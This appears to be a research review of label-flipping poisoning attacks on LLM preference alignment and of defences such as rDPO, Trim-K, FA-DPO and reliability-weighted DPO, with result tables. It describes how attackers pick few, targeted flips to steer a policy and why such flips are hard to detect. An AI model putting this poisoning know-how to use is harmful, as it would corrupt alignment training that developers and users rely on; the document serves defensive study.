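Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, asked how few flips could produce a given policy. Their theory assumes a linear reward model on fixed features, so the labels affect the trained model only through one sum per feature. Suppose a model has a single feature, which differs between the two answers by 1, 1 and 2 in three comparisons, and annotators marked the first answer as better each time. Flipping the first two labels changes the training loss in the same way as flipping the third, so one flip can replace two.

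Let pᵢ be the original probability that annotators prefer the first answer in comparison i, and tᵢ\* the probability under some planned attack. The cheapest equivalent attack solves

minimise Σ|tᵢ − pᵢ|, with Σtᵢdᵢ = Σtᵢ\*dᵢ and every tᵢ between 0 and 1.

This is a linear programme, so it is much easier to solve than the bilevel problem behind ALFA. But it starts from an attack that already works and treats labels as fractions. When each comparison has one actual label, the attacker has to round the solution, so the two attacks are no longer exactly equivalent.

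How much an attacker can reduce the number of flips depends on how many comparisons there are for each feature. On artificial data, Kusaka and colleagues could reduce it once there were about five times as many comparisons as features. They also prove that adding features to a fixed description of the answers never lowers the number of flips needed to reach a given target.

They then trained full language models with DPO, so that the features changed during training. They started from RLHFPoison, an earlier attack that makes answers longer, with 5% of the labels flipped. The data came from two public preference sets, PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 comparisons) and HH-RLHF (160,800).

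| Data | Model | Reduction in flips | Extra answer length, original attack | Extra answer length, fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7b | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13b | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7b | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-13b | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

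As the theory predicts, the savings were larger on the larger data set and smaller for models with more features. But reducing the attack weakened it on HH-RLHF, halving its effect on Phi-3.5-mini. These results compare the reduced attack only with the full 5%, so they do not show how much better it is than simply dropping some of the original flips. The figures for the Llama models on HH-RLHF are also uncertain, with standard errors of 36 and 55 percentage points for the original attack.

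### Defences for log-linear policies

Robust DPO, or rDPO, corrects the loss for a known rate η of random flips. With L(y) for the loss on the recorded label, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss as

[(1 − η)L(y) − ηL(−y)] / (1 − 2η).

If every label has the same independent chance η of being wrong, the corrected loss equals the clean loss on average. Since L(−y) = L(y) + y·f, the corrected loss for a recorded label y is L(y) − y·f·η/(1 − 2η). The correction therefore pushes the model harder towards every recorded label, including the wrong ones. In a log-linear policy, it multiplies the effect of each flip on the gradient by 1/(1 − 2η), or 2.5 when η = 0.3. These effects partly cancel out when flips are random, but an attacker can choose flips that all push the model in the same direction.

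Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, tested Trim-K, a defence that does not depend on flips being random. It removes the r comparisons with the largest values of β‖d‖, where r is the most flips the defender expects. Flipping these comparisons would change the gradient most. An attacker who only flips labels cannot alter this ranking, because a flip reverses d without changing its length. A softer version gives these comparisons less weight instead of removing them.

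The researchers flipped 30% of the labels in 160,000 SHP comparisons, then trained log-linear policies on them using 384 features from a small frozen text encoder. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a policy trained on clean labels, so lower is better. Regularisation here means an extra penalty for moving away from the reference parameters.

| Method | No flips | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
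|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with regularisation | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with regularisation | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

The correction for random noise was the best method against random flips but the worst of these methods against targeted ones. Trimming alone also made the targeted attack worse. It removed only 42% of the targeted flips, and most of the comparisons it discarded were correctly labelled. Regularisation provided most of the protection, and WDPO, an existing method for handling changes in the data distribution, did even better.

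The guarantee for Trim-K covers any r flips, but its explicit limit on the damage is never lower than the limit with no defence. Let S be the sum of the r largest scores, δ the next largest score, and n the number of comparisons. Without a defence, r flips can change the average gradient by at most S/n. With Trim-K, the explicit limit is (S + rδ)/n + rδ/(n − r). This limit allows for the information lost when Trim-K removes good comparisons, and a sharper limit that uses the actual loss may be lower.

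Defending against a smaller attack can make the result worse. When Yang and colleagues flipped 5% of 6,000 comparisons in each of three data sets, every regularised method ended up further from the clean policy than undefended DPO. In another test, with 20% of the labels flipped, they used a clean policy, which a real defender would not have, to choose how many comparisons to trim. For the versions without regularisation, the best choice was to trim nothing in 16 of 18 cases.

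With a small non-linear policy (eight hidden units, still on frozen features) and 30% of preferences flipped, trimming with regularisation came about 19% closer to the clean policy than regularisation alone, but the proofs do not cover this model.

### Defences tested on full language models

Annotators may make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others, for instance when the answers are long. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip probability ηᵢ for each comparison. If the language model gives the recorded label a probability P, their method, FA-DPO, minimises

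−log[(1 − ηᵢ)P + ηᵢ(1 − P)].

A comparison with ηᵢ = 0.5 has no effect on training, and one with a higher ηᵢ pushes the model towards the opposite label. The method estimates ηᵢ by logistic regression on features such as answer length and the language model's confidence, and updates the estimates as the language model trains.

The table shows how often models trained on data with 40% of the labels flipped preferred the better answer in clean test comparisons. UltraFeedback and HH_Golden are public preference datasets.

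| Model | Data | DPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | UltraFeedback | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| Pythia-1B | HH_Golden | 58.6% | 56.8% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | UltraFeedback | 65.0% | 64.0% | 78.9% |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 62.1% | 63.1% | 78.5% |

FA-DPO led by a large margin, but on a test that suited it. The simulated flips followed a logistic rule based on the same kinds of features that FA-DPO uses, although the researchers gave the defence only the lengths. An attacker who selects comparisons for their effect on a target policy need not follow such a rule.

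Accuracy on comparisons is also an imperfect measure of answer quality. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, DPO's accuracy on Pythia-1B fell from 68.2% to near chance, but the trained model's answers still beat those of the model before DPO 64.4% of the time, compared with 67.0% on the original labels. On HH_Golden, this win rate fell from 87.0% to 26.9%.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) estimates a reliability weight for each comparison without assuming that any features explain the flips. A weight of 1 keeps the label, ½ ignores it and 0 reverses it. As the share of flipped labels rose from 10 to 30%, the fine-tuned language model's win rate did not fall, and it exceeded that of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels.

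The proof that the method recovers the preference direction covers only a linear model and assumes that the first fit points roughly in the right direction. That fit is ordinary DPO on the received labels, so an attack strong enough to reverse its direction would break the assumption.

### Telling attacks from honest disagreement

Beating DPO trained on unflipped labels is less surprising if many of those labels were doubtful to begin with. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, trained a reward model on all the human labels in each of two public preference sets, then flipped every label that the model disagreed with. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries of forum posts. They used DPO to fine-tune one copy of a 3-billion-parameter model on the original labels and another on the flipped version, then had another language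 model compare each copy's answers with those from before DPO. Flipping the labels raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR.

With 4,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the gain on TL;DR could be chance. The reward model made the labels more consistent with the majority pattern, which may help training even where the minority view was reasonable, so the gain on HH-RLHF does not prove that a quarter of its labels were wrong. These flips also had the opposite aim to an attack, since they strengthened the patterns already in the data.

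*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that more than 30% of examples in two other preference datasets contain disagreement. It attributes fewer than a quarter of those cases to annotation error and the rest to ambiguous tasks and differences of opinion.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that inconsistent answers in two data sets leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgement about harm for 18.6% of prompts. A one-sided pattern of odd labels is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

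All this makes deliberate flips hard to find. Suppose a data set has 100,000 comparisons, a good reward model disagrees with 20% of the honest labels, and an attacker flips 1,000 labels. Even if the model disagrees with every flipped label, it will flag 20,800 labels in total, of which fewer than 5% are malicious. A defender could relabel all the flagged comparisons without asking why they are wrong, as in the HH-RLHF experiment. But the defender's reward model would also learn from the flipped labels, so it might disagree with the honest ones, a familiar problem in sanitisation.

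Even a perfect reward model could not reliably identify flipped labels. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is equally likely to be flipped or not, the best possible test on one annotation is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|f|)), where f is the true difference in reward. This is 27% for a difference of 1 and 5% for a difference of 3. If only 5% of labels are flipped, a label that contradicts a true difference of 1 has about a one-in-eight chance of being a flip. Identifying every flip among 100,000 comparisons would require differences above about 11.5, and honest annotators would almost never disagree about differences that large.

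The effect of flipping a preference label on a log-linear policy depends on how much the two answers differ in their features, not on how much better one of them is. Flipping the label on two very different answers of similar quality can therefore have a large effect on the policy while looking like a difference in taste.

More annotations of the same comparison would make such a flip easier to spot, but major public data sets provide only one annotator's label or a single consensus label for each comparison. An older method, Crowd-BT, estimates a reliability weight for each annotator rather than for each comparison. This could help if a few accounts supplied most of the flips and the developer recorded who gave each label.
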